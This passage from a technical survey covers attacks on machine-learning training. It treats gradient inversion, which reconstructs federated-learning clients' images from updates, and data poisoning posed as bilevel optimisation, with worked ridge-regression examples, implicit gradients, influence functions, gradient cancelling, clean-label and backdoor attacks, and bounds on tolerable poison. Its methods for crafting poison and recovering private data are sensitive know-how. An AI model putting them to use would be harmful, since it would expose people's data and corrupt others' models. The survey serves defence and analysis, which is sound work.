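That last assumption often fails. The matching objective can have many local minima or be too flat to guide a search. Valadi and colleagues attacked YOLOv8-nano, a small object detector, and found that the objective varied by only about 10⁻¹⁰ between random noise and the true image. The attack returned a uniform image in ordinary single-precision arithmetic but recovered faint but visible structure in double precision.

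To find out why attacks fail, researchers moved in small steps from random noise to the true image and compared each step with ten random steps of the same length. For three object detectors in their training configuration, at least one of the random steps improved the gradient match more than the step towards the true image did at 88 to 97 per cent of the points, so a search starting from noise has no useful direction to follow at those points.

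In two image classifiers adapted to small CIFAR-10 images, ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T, the step towards the true image nearly always beat the random steps, yet full attacks failed. When Valadi and colleagues started the attack from the true image mixed with noise, the result was only as good as the starting point. They infer that many inputs match the gradient about equally well. This is plausible, but a search that gets stuck near its starting point could produce the same pattern. The step comparison was also uninformative at 224 × 224 pixels, where the random steps never won for any model, including those that resisted attack.

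### Lower bounds for noisy and pruned gradients

A lower bound on reconstruction error covers every attack, including those nobody has invented. *Data Reconstruction Attacks and Defenses* proves one for two-layer networks with random weights, like those the tensor attack uses. With d input features, m neurons and Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the error is at least of order

σ√(d/m)

up to logarithmic factors. Quadrupling the width halves the bound, because the attacker has more noisy measurements to average. The tensor attack achieves an error of order (B + σ)√(d/m) on a batch of B records. The two expressions agree on the effect of d and m, but they leave a gap in the effect of batch size.

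Pruning a gradient means setting its smallest entries to zero. It changes the bound to

σ√(d/((1 − p̂)m))

where p̂ is the share of the Jacobian's squared entries that pruning removes. (The printed definition gives the share that remains, which would make heavier pruning less protective, so it appears to be inverted.) Removing three-quarters of that sensitivity doubles the bound. Removing many entries that hardly depend on the data barely changes it. Clipping without noise gives no protection against the tensor attack, but it makes any noise that the client adds afterwards larger relative to the gradient.

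These are minimax bounds, so every attack does at least this badly on some batch, but not necessarily on the batch a particular client holds. The bounds are zero when σ = 0, so they give no guarantee for the unmodified gradients used in most experiments.

Huang, Samaraweera and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Practical Homomorphic Encryption for Federated Learning*, build on a bound by Chen and colleagues that is not limited to two layers. It puts the average squared error at no less than a quantity proportional to

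d² / (E[tr F] + d·λ_P)

where F measures the information that the released gradient carries about the data, tr F is the sum of its diagonal entries, and λ_P measures how much the prior reveals. For Gaussian noise F is JJᵀ/σ², so the bound brings together the Jacobian and the Bayesian account. It can be loose. If JJᵀ has eigenvalues 1 and 0.01 and the prior adds nothing, the formula gives about 4σ², while the least-squares error is 101σ².

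*A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) gives a different kind of bound. If moving the input by one unit can move the gradient by at most ℓ, then any input that exactly reproduces an altered gradient g′ lies at least ‖g′ − g‖/ℓ from the true input. For a fixed ℓ and DP-SGD noise, this distance grows with the square root of the number of parameters, whereas the two-layer bound falls as the network widens. The bounds differ because Ren and Zhang assume that some input reproduces the noisy gradient exactly, but an image with thousands of pixels can't reproduce arbitrary noise in millions of gradient entries. A sensible attacker looks for the closest match, which averages away much of the noise, and Ren and Zhang's bound does not limit this attack.

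### Tests under realistic conditions

Early demonstrations mostly used small images and a single training step. Recent evaluations still use a passive server, but with more realistic models and client training.

Du and colleagues varied the number of local steps a client takes before it reports. They measured results by LPIPS, a distance between the features that a trained network extracts from two images, and treated anything above 0.1 as unrecognisable. For a client with four CIFAR-10 images, the distance rose from 0.019 after one step to 0.123 after two and 0.252 after eight. With an attack that used a pretrained generator, the distance was still below 0.1 after two steps but above it after four. The FedAvg client described earlier takes 240 steps. With one step on ResNet-18, attacks worked well on images smaller than 64 × 64 in batches of fewer than 30, and had difficulty with larger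 ones.

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, ran Geiping and colleagues' attack for 24,000 steps on 64 images from each dataset. Larger batches, higher resolution, deeper networks and further training all made reconstruction worse. A single image was harder to recover from ResNet-50 than a batch of 64 was from ResNet-18. Reconstruction was also worse when images shared a label. In a batch of four CIFAR-10 images, structural similarity (SSIM, which is 1 for identical images) fell from 0.74 with four different labels to 0.41 with one shared label.

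They also tested FedAvg with three levels of knowledge about the client's learning rate, batch size and number of passes through its data. These are the LPIPS distances for CIFAR-100 with local batches of 16:

| Passes through the data | Attacker simulates the client's training exactly | Attacker simulates it with wrong settings | Attacker treats the update as one gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
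| 2 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that FedAvg itself resists the attack. The evidence is weaker for an attacker who knows the batch size and number of passes, because that attacker did no worse after five passes than after one. A server may well know both, since they are settings of the FedAvg algorithm. However, Du and colleagues found almost no benefit from knowing the batch size in tests with up to ten steps.

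Valadi and colleagues gave the attacker easier conditions, with one local step, known labels and usually a single image. Among five modern classifiers trained on ImageNet at 224 × 224 pixels, only Swin-T leaked recognisable structure, and adding a second image to the batch reduced its reconstruction almost to noise. None of the three object detectors leaked under normal training. YOLOv8-nano leaked only when its batch normalisation used fixed averages instead of recomputing them from the client's image.

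Small design choices had large effects on the attack. It recovered the content of CIFAR-10 images from batches of 16 when ResNet-18 applied normalisation before each convolution, but failed when normalisation came afterwards, although the two versions have the same depth and width.

### Does a failed search mean low risk?

Du and colleagues describe gradient inversion as constrained, fragile and easy to defend against. Valadi and colleagues call image reconstruction improbable in modern, well-tuned vision models when the attacker has no learned prior. Judgements about this risk can affect whether federated learning is used in practice. In a Swedish pilot, two healthcare providers used it to predict readmission after heart failure. Sweden's privacy regulator concluded that the model weights might expose patient data through gradient inversion, and the project was not extended.

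*Data Reconstruction Attacks and Defenses* argues that experiments of this kind can't separate a successful defence from a weak attack. For example, Soteria, a defence that perturbs the gradient of one layer, withstood the attacks of Zhu and Geiping, but Balunović and colleagues defeated it early in training by ignoring that layer and matching the gradients of the rest. Valadi and colleagues also improved on earlier attacks by making better use of the same observations. Clients often share running averages from batch normalisation, which by default are 90% the server's previous value and 10% the client's own. The server knows the previous value, so it can subtract that share and recover the client's exact averages. For exact attacks, too, SPEAR's theorem shows that a gradient can determine a batch that nobody can extract in reasonable time.

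The experiments therefore support a claim about how difficult reconstruction is. With published attacks and no learned prior, a passive server is unlikely to recover recognisable photographs from a large modern classifier whose clients train for many steps. This protection may not last, because a server can store an update and attack it again when methods improve. Extra noise doesn't have this weakness if a lower bound applies to it.

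The claim is also narrower than "federated learning is safe in practice". Valadi and colleagues used one target image per setting, and they warn that common medical-imaging models, which are often small and work at low resolution, resemble the ones they found vulnerable. They also cite GradViT, an attack that uses a learned prior to reconstruct 224 × 224 images from vision transformers. Trained models resist attack better than untrained ones, but training from random weights still begins with vulnerable rounds, and later resistance doesn't protect the clients who took part in them.

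### Measuring how much leaked

All these results depend on a similarity score, which can be too high or too low. Pixel error compares values at the same position. Zhang and colleagues show a reconstructed dog whose head has moved slightly to the left, which makes the pixel error large although the picture is still easy to recognise. LPIPS tolerates the shift, so they used it for large images.

Perceptual scores have the opposite weakness when the secret is a small detail. Du and colleagues' reconstructions of clock photographs showed the outlines but not the time, and those of other images showed the background but lost the numbers and text. SSIM also rewards matching colours, so ConvNeXt-T's reconstruction scored 0.343 even though it had no visible objects, while Swin-T's partly recognisable one scored 0.387.

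Generators cause a further problem, because they can produce a realistic picture that contains no information from the gradient. When Guo and colleagues replaced the real gradient with random noise, a generator-based attack still produced plausible images of the right kind of object from the label alone. In *Images in Motion?* (2025), Rasul, Alqobaisi and colleagues recovered video frames at 32 × 32 pixels and sharpened them with image-enhancement software. When that software has only one frame to work from, the detail it adds comes from its own training data.

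A fairer measure compares each reconstruction with the best one the attacker could make without the gradient, as Balle and colleagues do with their baseline κ. It should also test whether the reconstruction reveals the information that matters, such as the time shown on a clock.

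## Data poisoning as an optimisation problem

Gradient leakage attacks reconstruct training records from a model update, whereas a poisoner chooses records for their effect on a model that someone else will train. That effect appears only after training, so the poisoner has to solve an optimisation problem (choosing the records) that contains another (training the model).

Let D be the clean training data, P the poison, and 𝒜 the set of poisons that the attacker is allowed to use. The victim trains on everything and obtains

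θ*(P) = the θ that minimises L_train(θ; D ∪ P)

and the attacker chooses P from 𝒜 to

maximise J(θ*(P))

where J is the attacker's objective. Mathematicians call this a bilevel problem. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, treat it as a Stackelberg game, the economists' model of a leader who moves first and a follower who makes the best response. The attacker leads, and the victim follows simply by training as usual.

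### A model with one parameter

Ridge regression is a case where anyone can solve the inner problem by hand. The model predicts wx for an input x, and training minimises

½ Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)² + ½w²

where the last term is a penalty on large weights. Setting the derivative to zero gives

w = Σxᵢyᵢ / (Σxᵢ² + 1)

Nine records with x = 1 and y = 1 give w = 9/10 = 0.9. Adding one record with x = 3 and y = −3 makes the numerator 9 − 9 = 0, so w = 0 and the model predicts zero for every input. If J is the loss on a clean record, ½(w − 1)², the added record raises it from 0.005 to 0.5.

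When x and y must both lie between −3 and 3, no single added record does more damage than this one. Without that limit, adding a record with x = 1 and y = −20 moves w to −1. The set of allowed records therefore matters as much as the number added.

### What the attacker may change

Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, define allowed sets for attackers who alter existing data, while Lu and colleagues focus on attackers who can only add to it. The table applies each set to one record of the ridge example, with values still limited to between −3 and 3.

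| Allowed set | The attacker may | Strongest change to one record | New w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | Add up to k records | Add x = 3, y = −3 | 0 |
| Substitution | Replace up to k records | Replace a clean record with x = 3, y = −3 | −0.06 |
| Label change | Alter y on up to k records | Change y from 1 to −3 | 0.5 |
| Bounded perturbation, labels fixed | Move x by at most 0.1 on up to k records | Change x from 1 to 1.1 | 0.89 |

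Substitution does slightly more than injection because it also removes a clean record. Lu and colleagues consider injection the more realistic threat, since altering existing records normally means breaking into the victim's database. Label changes suit an attacker who works as an annotator. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026) studies a regression version in which the attacker can shift the outcomes of real records within a budget. Bounded perturbation suits an attacker whose own photographs end up in the training set and whose changes must go unnoticed by the people labelling the photographs. Researchers call this a clean-label attack.

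Some sets also make the search harder. An attacker who moves x can follow a gradient because the problem is continuous, but choosing which k labels to flip is a combinatorial problem. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, notes that finding the best choice is NP-hard.

### What the attacker wants

All kinds of poisoning share the same inner problem and differ only in the outer objective. In Cinà and colleagues' formulation, V is a set of clean validation records, and V_t is a set of inputs with the labels the attacker wants the model to give them.

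| Kind of poisoning | Outer objective |
|---|---|
| Indiscriminate | Maximise L(V) |
| Targeted | Minimise L(V) + L(V_t), where V_t holds the chosen inputs |
| Backdoor | Minimise L(V) + L(V_t), where every input in V_t contains the trigger |

The term L(V) in the last two rows keeps the model accurate on everything else.

A model with one parameter can't separate these goals, because changing w changes every prediction. Suppose the records have a second feature t, with its own weight v and the same penalty, and t is zero in all nine clean records. Adding one record with x = 1, t = 3 and y = −1 gives w = 0.88 and v = −0.56. The prediction for a clean record falls only from 0.9 to 0.88, but the same record with t = 3 gets −0.81. If the attacker can set t when the model is in use, this is a backdoor. If t equals 3 in one person's record, it is a targeted attack on that person. Because t is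 zero in the clean data, the poison record determines v almost alone, and a test on clean data can't reveal v's effect.

### The implicit gradient

To improve a poison record x by gradient ascent, the attacker needs to know how J changes with x. J depends on x only through the trained parameters, and retraining the model for every small change to x would be slow.

The way round this uses the fact that the gradient of the training loss is zero at the minimum. Write the loss of the poison record as ℓ(x, θ) and that of everything else, including any penalty, as F(θ). Then

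∇F(θ*) + ∇ℓ(x, θ*) = 0

where ∇ is the derivative with respect to θ. When x moves by a small amount dx, θ* must move by some dθ that keeps the sum at zero:

H dθ + (∂ₓ∇ℓ) dx = 0

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the whole training loss. Solving for dθ and applying the chain rule gives the implicit gradient, with L_target as the loss that J measures:

dL_target/dx = −∇L_targetᵀ H⁻¹ ∂ₓ∇ℓ

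The rightmost factor, ∂ₓ∇ℓ, is the rate at which the poison record's parameter gradient changes as the record changes. H⁻¹ converts that change into a shift in the training minimum. The shift is large in directions where the training loss is nearly flat and small where it curves sharply. ∇L_target converts the shift into a change in the loss the attacker cares about. The minus sign appears because parameters move against a gradient.

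In the ridge example, the poison record's gradient is x(wx − y), and its derivative with respect to x is 2wx − y. At x = 3, y = −3 and w = 0, this derivative equals 3. The Hessian is 9 + 9 + 1 = 19, and ∇L_target is w − 1 = −1. The implicit gradient is therefore 3/19, or about 0.158. Moving x to 3.1 and retraining raises the target loss by 0.0154, close to the predicted 0.0158.

If the allowed set lets x grow while y stays at −3, gradient ascent continues to x ≈ 7.4, where w is about −0.20. Beyond that point the damage shrinks, because a line through the origin can pass through a distant point at height −3 with only a slight downward slope.

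Biggio, Nelson and Laskov used implicit differentiation in 2012 to poison support vector machines, an older kind of classifier. For a large network, H is too big to write out in full. ResNet-18, with 11 million parameters, has a Hessian with more than 100 trillion entries. Programs instead approximate the product of H⁻¹ and a vector iteratively. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026), which uses poisoning of a handwritten-digit classifier as one of its test problems, reduces the computation this takes by using a structured approximation to H.

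Logistic regression, the standard linear method for yes-or-no classification, has a convex loss, so any point where the gradient is zero is a minimum. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) replaces the inner problem with this zero-gradient condition, leaving a single optimisation problem.

### Influence functions

Statisticians had long used nearly the same formula to ask which records a result depends on. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought it into modern machine learning. Instead of moving a record, they give it slightly more weight in the training loss. The effect on the target loss, per unit of added weight, is

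−∇L_targetᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ

The formula differs from the implicit gradient only in its last factor. Removing a record sets its weight to zero, so the formula also estimates the effect of deletion without retraining. Koh and Liang showed that differentiating the formula with respect to x gives the attack that Biggio and colleagues had found by a different method.

The estimate is accurate only if the record has little effect on the Hessian. In the poisoned ridge model, the formula predicts that removing one clean record changes w by −1/19 = −0.053, and retraining gives −0.056. For the poison record, the formula predicts a rise of 9/19 = 0.47, about half the true rise of 0.9. It divides by all 19 units of curvature, but 9 of them come from the poison record and disappear when it is removed. Dividing by the remaining 10 gives exactly 0.9. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) applies this correction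 to each record in a group and adds the results to estimate the effect of removing the whole group. The plain formula is therefore least accurate for the extreme records a poisoner would want to plant, even in a model that satisfies all its assumptions.

Koh and Liang also used the implicit gradient for a targeted attack on an image classifier that distinguished dogs from fish. They attacked each of 591 test images separately. Altering one of the 1,800 training images flipped the prediction for 57 per cent of the test images, and altering ten flipped all but one. Two details limit how far this result applies to neural networks. Only the top layer was retrained, which makes the inner problem as simple as logistic regression. The changes were also smaller than the rounding in an ordinary 8-bit image file, so saving the poisoned image in that format would erase them.

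### Which models can poison reach?

An attacker can also start from the finished model. Suppose the attacker has chosen parameters θ that would do the desired damage. Training can settle there only if the total gradient is zero:

∇F(θ) + Σ ∇ℓ(p, θ) = 0, summing over the poison records p

The poison's gradients at θ must cancel those of the clean data and the penalty. In the ridge example with w = 0 as the goal, each clean record has gradient (0 − 1) × 1 = −1, for a total of −9, and the penalty adds nothing. The poison record has gradient 3 × (0 + 3) = 9, which brings the sum to zero, so the model stays at w = 0.

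If the attacker's goal is instead w = −1, the clean records contribute −18 and the penalty −1, so the poison must supply +19. With values limited to ±3, one record can supply at most 2.25 at this w, by taking x = 1.5 and y = −3. The attacker therefore needs nine records for w = −1, although one was enough for w = 0.

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, call parameters that satisfy this condition poisoning reachable. For least-squares regression with unlimited data values, any parameters are reachable with an arbitrarily small share of poison, as the single record with y = −20 illustrates. A penalty on the weights doesn't change that. Logistic regression is different. Let g(θ) be the average clean gradient at the target θ, and let ε be the number of poison records divided by the number of clean ones. When the inner product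 θ·g(θ) is positive, the clean data pull the parameters back towards zero, and the poison has to resist that pull. However extreme a poison record is, its own gradient has an inner product with θ of at least −0.278. The poison can therefore hold the model at θ only if

ε ≥ θ·g(θ) / 0.278

The limit exists because the gradient of the logistic loss is close to zero for a record that the model already classifies correctly with confidence. A poison record has to agree with the target model to hold the parameters in place, but its gradient shrinks as that agreement grows. In a least-squares model, by contrast, an extreme record keeps its full influence on the parameters.

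If the nine records all had x = 1 and a positive label, and the model were an unpenalised logistic regression, the inner product at θ = −1 would be 0.73. The threshold would then be 2.6 poison records per clean record, so the attacker would need 24 poison records to hold the model at θ = −1. When the inner product is negative, the threshold is zero.

For neural networks, the same reasoning gives a necessary but not sufficient condition. This condition also applies only to one chosen model under one loss function, so proving limits that hold for every learner requires a different argument.

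### Cancelling gradients in practice

Lu and colleagues use gradient descent to adjust the poisoned records until the total gradient at the target parameters is as close to zero as possible. The parameters stay fixed throughout, so this attack, called gradient cancelling, never solves the inner problem. They took most of their targets from an earlier method that damages a model by editing its weights directly. The table gives the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, after adding poison equal to 3 per cent of the clean data and retraining the model from scratch. Total gradient descent ascent is their own attack from 2022, which works on the bilevel problem directly.

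| Model and data | Total gradient descent ascent | Gradient matching | Gradient cancelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 2.8 | 3.3 | 23.0 |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 1.1 | 2.0 | 9.6 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 13.7 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 4.4 | 5.5 | 13.2 |

Earlier attempts to poison neural networks therefore failed partly because the poison was poorly optimised. But much of the improvement came from pixel values that no ordinary image contains. With 10 per cent poison, logistic regression lost 64 points of accuracy, but only 27 when the poison had to stay within the range of the clean images.

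The same experiments show that an attack below the threshold can fail to produce its target model and still produce one that is nearly as bad. The target model for logistic regression was 71 points less accurate than the clean one. Lu and colleagues report a threshold of 1.15 for it, using the formula for two classes because it predicted their results better. The bound they proved for ten classes is about a quarter of that, or 0.29. At ε = 0.1 the attack therefore provably could not produce the target model, but it still caused 90 per cent of the 71-point loss in accuracy.

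### Where the premises fail

The implicit gradient assumes that training has a unique minimum, that H is invertible there, and that training reaches it. The ridge penalty guarantees the first two. Neural networks usually have many minima, and two training runs on the same data can end at different ones, so θ*(P) isn't a single model. The Hessian of a neural network also often has zero or negative eigenvalues. The usual remedy, damping, makes the matrix invertible by adding a small constant to every eigenvalue, but it changes the quantity that the formula estimates. Developers also tend to stop training before the gradient reaches zero.

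Sosnin and colleagues avoid all three assumptions by replacing the minimum with the output of a specific training program whose starting parameters and data order are fixed. The problem is then well defined for any network, but the answer holds only for those starting parameters and that data order, and computing it exactly is feasible only for very small models.

Attackers also need to know something about the data. If a poisoner designs the record x = 3, y = −3 for nine clean records but the victim has ninety, the slope falls from 0.99 to 0.81 instead of to zero. Most indiscriminate attacks assume that the attacker has the clean training data, the model design and the training procedure. An attacker without these can train a substitute model on similar data and hope that the poison transfers. The separation between data-aware and data-oblivious poisoners shows that the missing knowledge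 can matter a great deal.

### How reliable are influence estimates?

Influence estimates agree well with retraining for linear models, but often do not for deep networks. *IMU* (2025) summarises experiments by Basu and colleagues in which the estimates often failed to predict the effect of retraining, and their accuracy depended on the network's depth, width and regularisation.

According to *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025), two large sources of error in the formula are the assumptions that training has converged and that retraining would start from the finished parameters. In a network, the formula comes closer to estimating the effect of raising the loss on the removed record while keeping the parameters and outputs near their current values. *Faithful and Fast Influence Function via Advanced Sampling* (2025) attributes some of the error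 to estimating H⁻¹ from randomly chosen training records to save computation.

Retraining is a noisy standard of comparison. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) removed single records from the training data of a small network. Differences between random seeds were much larger than the effect of any one record, and the correlation between predicted and actual results was close to zero. The predictions became accurate when the results were averaged over many seeds, so single records have predictable average effects. But the predictions came from differentiating through the training steps, not from the Hessian formula, so they are not evidence that influence functions find these effects.

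*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test for language models. It trained a second model without the sentences containing a particular grammatical construction or fact, and checked which abilities had disappeared. It then tested whether influence scores for the full model pointed to the removed sentences. The models were GPT-2-type, trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. The high-scoring sentences were relevant on average but did not always contain the property being tested, and the results varied with the property, the model size and the approximation to H.

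These errors hurt a defender more than an attacker. A defender who uses influence scores to find planted records can miss the most harmful ones. An attacker needs only a direction that improves the poison, and can train a private copy of the model to check whether the poison works.

### Aligning gradients instead

A more accurate alternative to the Hessian formula is unrolling, which runs some training steps and differentiates through them. MetaPoison, a targeted attack from 2020, unrolled two steps at a time on 24 models. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) estimated that MetaPoison needs about as much computation as 8,900 passes through the training data, and replaced it with a method that needs about as much as one pass.

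Their method resembles the gradient-matching attacks on federated learning, with the goal reversed. Take a target image x_t and the wrong label y_adv that the attacker wants it to receive. If the attacker could simply add that pair to the training data, the model would learn it. A clean-label attacker can't, but can make small changes to other images so that their combined gradient points the same way. The attack minimises

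1 − cos(∇ℓ(x_t, y_adv), Σ ∇ℓ(p))

where the sum runs over the poison images p, and the parameters are those of a model already trained on clean data. It involves no inner minimum and no Hessian, and each step differentiates only through the poisoned images.

A training step θ ← θ − ηg changes the attacker's loss L_adv by about −η ∇L_adv·g. If the training gradient g is less than 90 degrees from ∇L_adv and the step is small, training also lowers the attacker's loss. Geiping and colleagues proved a version of this for gradient descent, provided the two gradients stay aligned. The attack enforces alignment at only one set of parameters, so whether it lasts through a full training run has to be tested by experiment.

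In the ridge example, the clean gradient and the penalty cancel at w = 0.9, while the poison record's gradient is 17.1. The first step therefore depends only on the poison and lowers w. As w falls, the opposing gradient from the clean records grows, until all the terms cancel at w = 0. Alignment at the start shows which way w will move but not where it will stop. Gradient cancelling fixes the stopping point, but training may not reach it when the loss has several minima.

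Geiping and colleagues altered 0.1 per cent of the ImageNet training images, by less than 8 of the 256 brightness levels, and caused a ResNet-34 trained from scratch to misclassify chosen images.

### Results under common conditions

Other clean-label attacks avoid most of the inner problem by assuming the victim keeps a pretrained network fixed and trains only a new final layer. In a feature collision attack, the poisoner alters an image until the fixed network represents it almost exactly as it represents the target. The final layer then tends to give both the same label.

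Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, found that the success of poisoning attacks depended heavily on the experimental set-up. They reproduced a feature collision attack that succeeded 92 per cent of the time, but only 51 per cent when the victim used ordinary SGD and routine image flips and crops. Under the same changes, the success rate of Convex Polytope, which surrounds the target with several poisons in feature space, fell from 88 to 19 per cent. Mirroring the target image cut the success rate of feature collision to 7 per cent, which matters for any attacker who can't control the exact photograph.

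They then gave every attack the same poison budget in each setting and limited changes to 8 brightness levels. The percentages below are success rates.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, final layer only, known network | CIFAR-10, final layer only, unknown network | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22 | 7 | 1.3 | 4 |
| Convex Polytope | 33 | 7 | 0.7 | 0 |
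| Bullseye Polytope | 85 | 8.5 | 2.3 | 44 |
| *Witches' Brew* | not tested | not tested | 26 | 32 |

Gradient alignment was the only one of these attacks that succeeded fairly often against CIFAR-10 models trained from scratch, and even it worked only about one time in four. Bullseye Polytope, a refinement of Convex Polytope, did very well against a fixed network known to the attacker but poorly against an unknown one. Its lead on TinyImageNet, 44 per cent to 32, is weak evidence because each rate comes from only 25 trials, a difference of 11 successes to 8.

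Poisoning the same percentage of the data does not make two experiments comparable. When Schwarzschild and colleagues held the poisoned share at 1 per cent and varied the size of the dataset, success rates changed substantially, with no consistent trend across attacks.

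## How much poisoned data any learner can tolerate

A failed attack doesn't prove that a learner is safe, because a better attack may follow, as gradient cancelling did. Limits that hold for every learner need proofs, and one of the oldest comes from Michael Kearns and Ming Li. In their model, each record reaches the learner clean with probability 1 − β. Otherwise the adversary supplies any record it likes. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows both the right answer and the learner's internal state. Kearns and Li proved that a learner can guarantee an error rate of ε only if

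β ≤ ε/(1 + ε)

The proof uses two hypotheses, which are candidate rules for labelling inputs. They agree on an input x₁ and disagree on another input x₂, and one of them is correct. Suppose x₂ makes up a share ε of the clean data and x₁ the rest. A clean x₂ with the right label then arrives with probability (1 − β)ε. The adversary always submits x₂ with the wrong label, which arrives with probability β. If

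β = (1 − β)ε

then x₂ arrives equally often with each label, whichever hypothesis is correct. No amount of data or computing power can separate the two hypotheses, so the learner picks the wrong one half the time and has error ε. Solving for β gives ε/(1 + ε). With more poison, the adversary could do the same to a more common input and force a larger error.

For ε = 0.1, the limit on the poisoned fraction is β ≈ 0.091. Out of 1,100 records, about 1,000 are clean, and about 100 of those are x₂ with the right label. The 100 poison records show x₂ with the wrong label, so the learner sees each label about equally often at x₂.

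The result applies widely. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) note in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* that any hypothesis class (the set of hypotheses available to a learner) with at least three members contains a suitable pair. The proof assumes that the trained model gives a fixed answer at x₂. If the model instead answers at random there, with equal odds, its error is only ε/2, and the same attack rules out only values of β above 2ε/(1 + 2ε), or 0.167 in the example.

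### Adding records and replacing them

Statisticians often use a simpler model, which Peter Huber introduced in 1964. The data come from a mixture

(1 − β)D + βQ

where D is the clean distribution and Q is any distribution the adversary chooses. The adversary commits to Q in advance, and chance decides which records come from it. Kearns and Li's adversary can react to earlier records, but their attack submits the same record every time. It therefore works in Huber's model too, with Q producing only x₂ with the wrong label.

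As in the ridge regression example, an adversary who chooses which records to replace does more damage because the replacement also removes evidence. Among 1,100 clean records from the same distribution, x₂ occurs about 110 times. Changing the label on 55 of these produces a tie, so altering 5 per cent of the records has the same effect as supplying a random 9.1 per cent of them.

Learning theorists call corruption of a random subset of the data "malicious noise" and corruption of a subset the attacker chooses "nasty noise". *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two for algorithms that run in reasonable time. The results differed sharply depending on whether the algorithm must work for every data distribution or only one fixed distribution.

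### Poison aimed at one test point

A loan applicant who can alter a bank's training data cares only about the decision on their own loan. In the formal model, the adversary first picks a data distribution, and the challenger draws n training records and a test point from it. The adversary sees the records and the test point, then replaces up to ηn of the records, where η is now the poisoned fraction, not the learning rate. The error is the probability that the learner then gets the test point wrong.

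The best achievable error depends on the flexibility of the hypothesis class, measured by its VC dimension d. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane have d = 3, because lines can split the corners of a triangle into two groups in every possible way, but no set of four points can be split in every way.

Hanneke and colleagues proved that the best achievable error is of order dη when some hypothesis in the class is perfect on clean data. A simple attack shows why no learner can do much better. Take d inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Let d − 1 of them be rare, with probability slightly below η each, and let the last make up the rest of the data. If the test point is a rare input, the adversary can usually replace every record of it with copies of the common input. The remaining data contain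 no information about the rare input's label, so the learner mislabels it half the time, and the overall error is about (d − 1)η/2. An adversary who didn't know the test point would have to replace the records of all the rare inputs, which would take d − 1 times as many replacements.

Hanneke and colleagues achieve this rate by splitting the data into about 7ηn groups, training a model on each, and taking a majority vote. With a million records and η = 0.001, there are 7,000 groups of about 143 records. The adversary can alter 1,000 records and so affect at most one group in seven. It can reverse a correct vote only if at least 5/14 of the models (a half minus a seventh) would be wrong without the attack. A model trained on m clean records can have an error of order d/m, which here is 7dη, so the adversary can reverse the vote on only a fraction of test points of order dη. The margin of the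 vote also gives a guarantee for each prediction from a given dataset.

### When no hypothesis is perfect

Real labels contain mistakes and ambiguous cases, so even the best hypothesis usually has some error, which theorists call OPT. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, proved that the smallest achievable error above OPT in this setting is of order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors. Only a randomised learner can achieve it.

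Suppose, for example, that there is only one input, and its label is the toss of a coin of unknown bias. The obvious method is to predict whichever side came up more often. But if the coin is fair, one side typically leads by only about √n after n tosses. An adversary who has seen the test label can almost always reverse the majority by changing a small multiple of √n tosses, which raises the error from 1/2 to nearly 1. Hanneke and colleagues proved that for every deterministic learner there is some case like this, in which the adversary can force an error of about 2·OPT or more.

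A randomised learner can instead take the majority of about 1/η tosses chosen at random. On average, only one of these is poisoned, and one changed toss can alter the result only when the vote is nearly tied, which happens with probability of order √η. The smaller sample also makes a slight bias harder to detect, but this reduces accuracy by at most about √η.

For a class of m hypotheses, Chornomaz and colleagues choose hypothesis h with probability proportional to

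exp(−t·L(h))

where L(h) is the share of training records that h gets wrong. Poisoning changes each L(h) by at most η, so it changes each hypothesis's probability by at most a factor of e^(2tη). A small t therefore limits the adversary's influence, while a large t favours accurate hypotheses. The loss of accuracy on the training data is at most (ln m)/t. Setting t = √((ln m)/η) balances the two effects at order √(η ln m). For an infinite class, the learner first picks a finite set of representative hypotheses, and d replaces ln m up to logarithmic factors. The selection rule comes from work on differential privacy.

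The adversary may even see the learner's random numbers before altering the data. Let q be the probability of predicting heads after training. The learner draws a number r between 0 and 1 and predicts heads if r ≤ q. If poisoning can move q by at most 0.1, it can change the prediction only when r falls between the old and new values of q, which happens at most a tenth of the time whether or not the adversary knows r. However, the adversary must choose the data distribution without knowing r. Otherwise it would face a deterministic learner and could pick a coin bias at which a little poisoning flips the prediction.

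For d = 10 and η = 0.001, the rate is 0.01 with a perfect hypothesis and 0.1 without one. Reducing the poison a hundredfold divides the first figure by 100 but the second only by 10. These figures show how the error scales and don't predict its size. The upper bound that Chornomaz and colleagues proved is

36√(dη) · ln(e/(dη))

which is about 20 here, although an error rate can't exceed 1. With d = 10, the bound falls below 1 only when fewer than about four records in ten million are poisoned. The matching lower bound is √(dη)/36, or 0.003. Collecting more data doesn't remove the problem if the poisoned fraction stays the same. For every learner, there is a single distribution on which the excess error remains of order √(dη) for infinitely many sample sizes.

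### Small changes to a large sample

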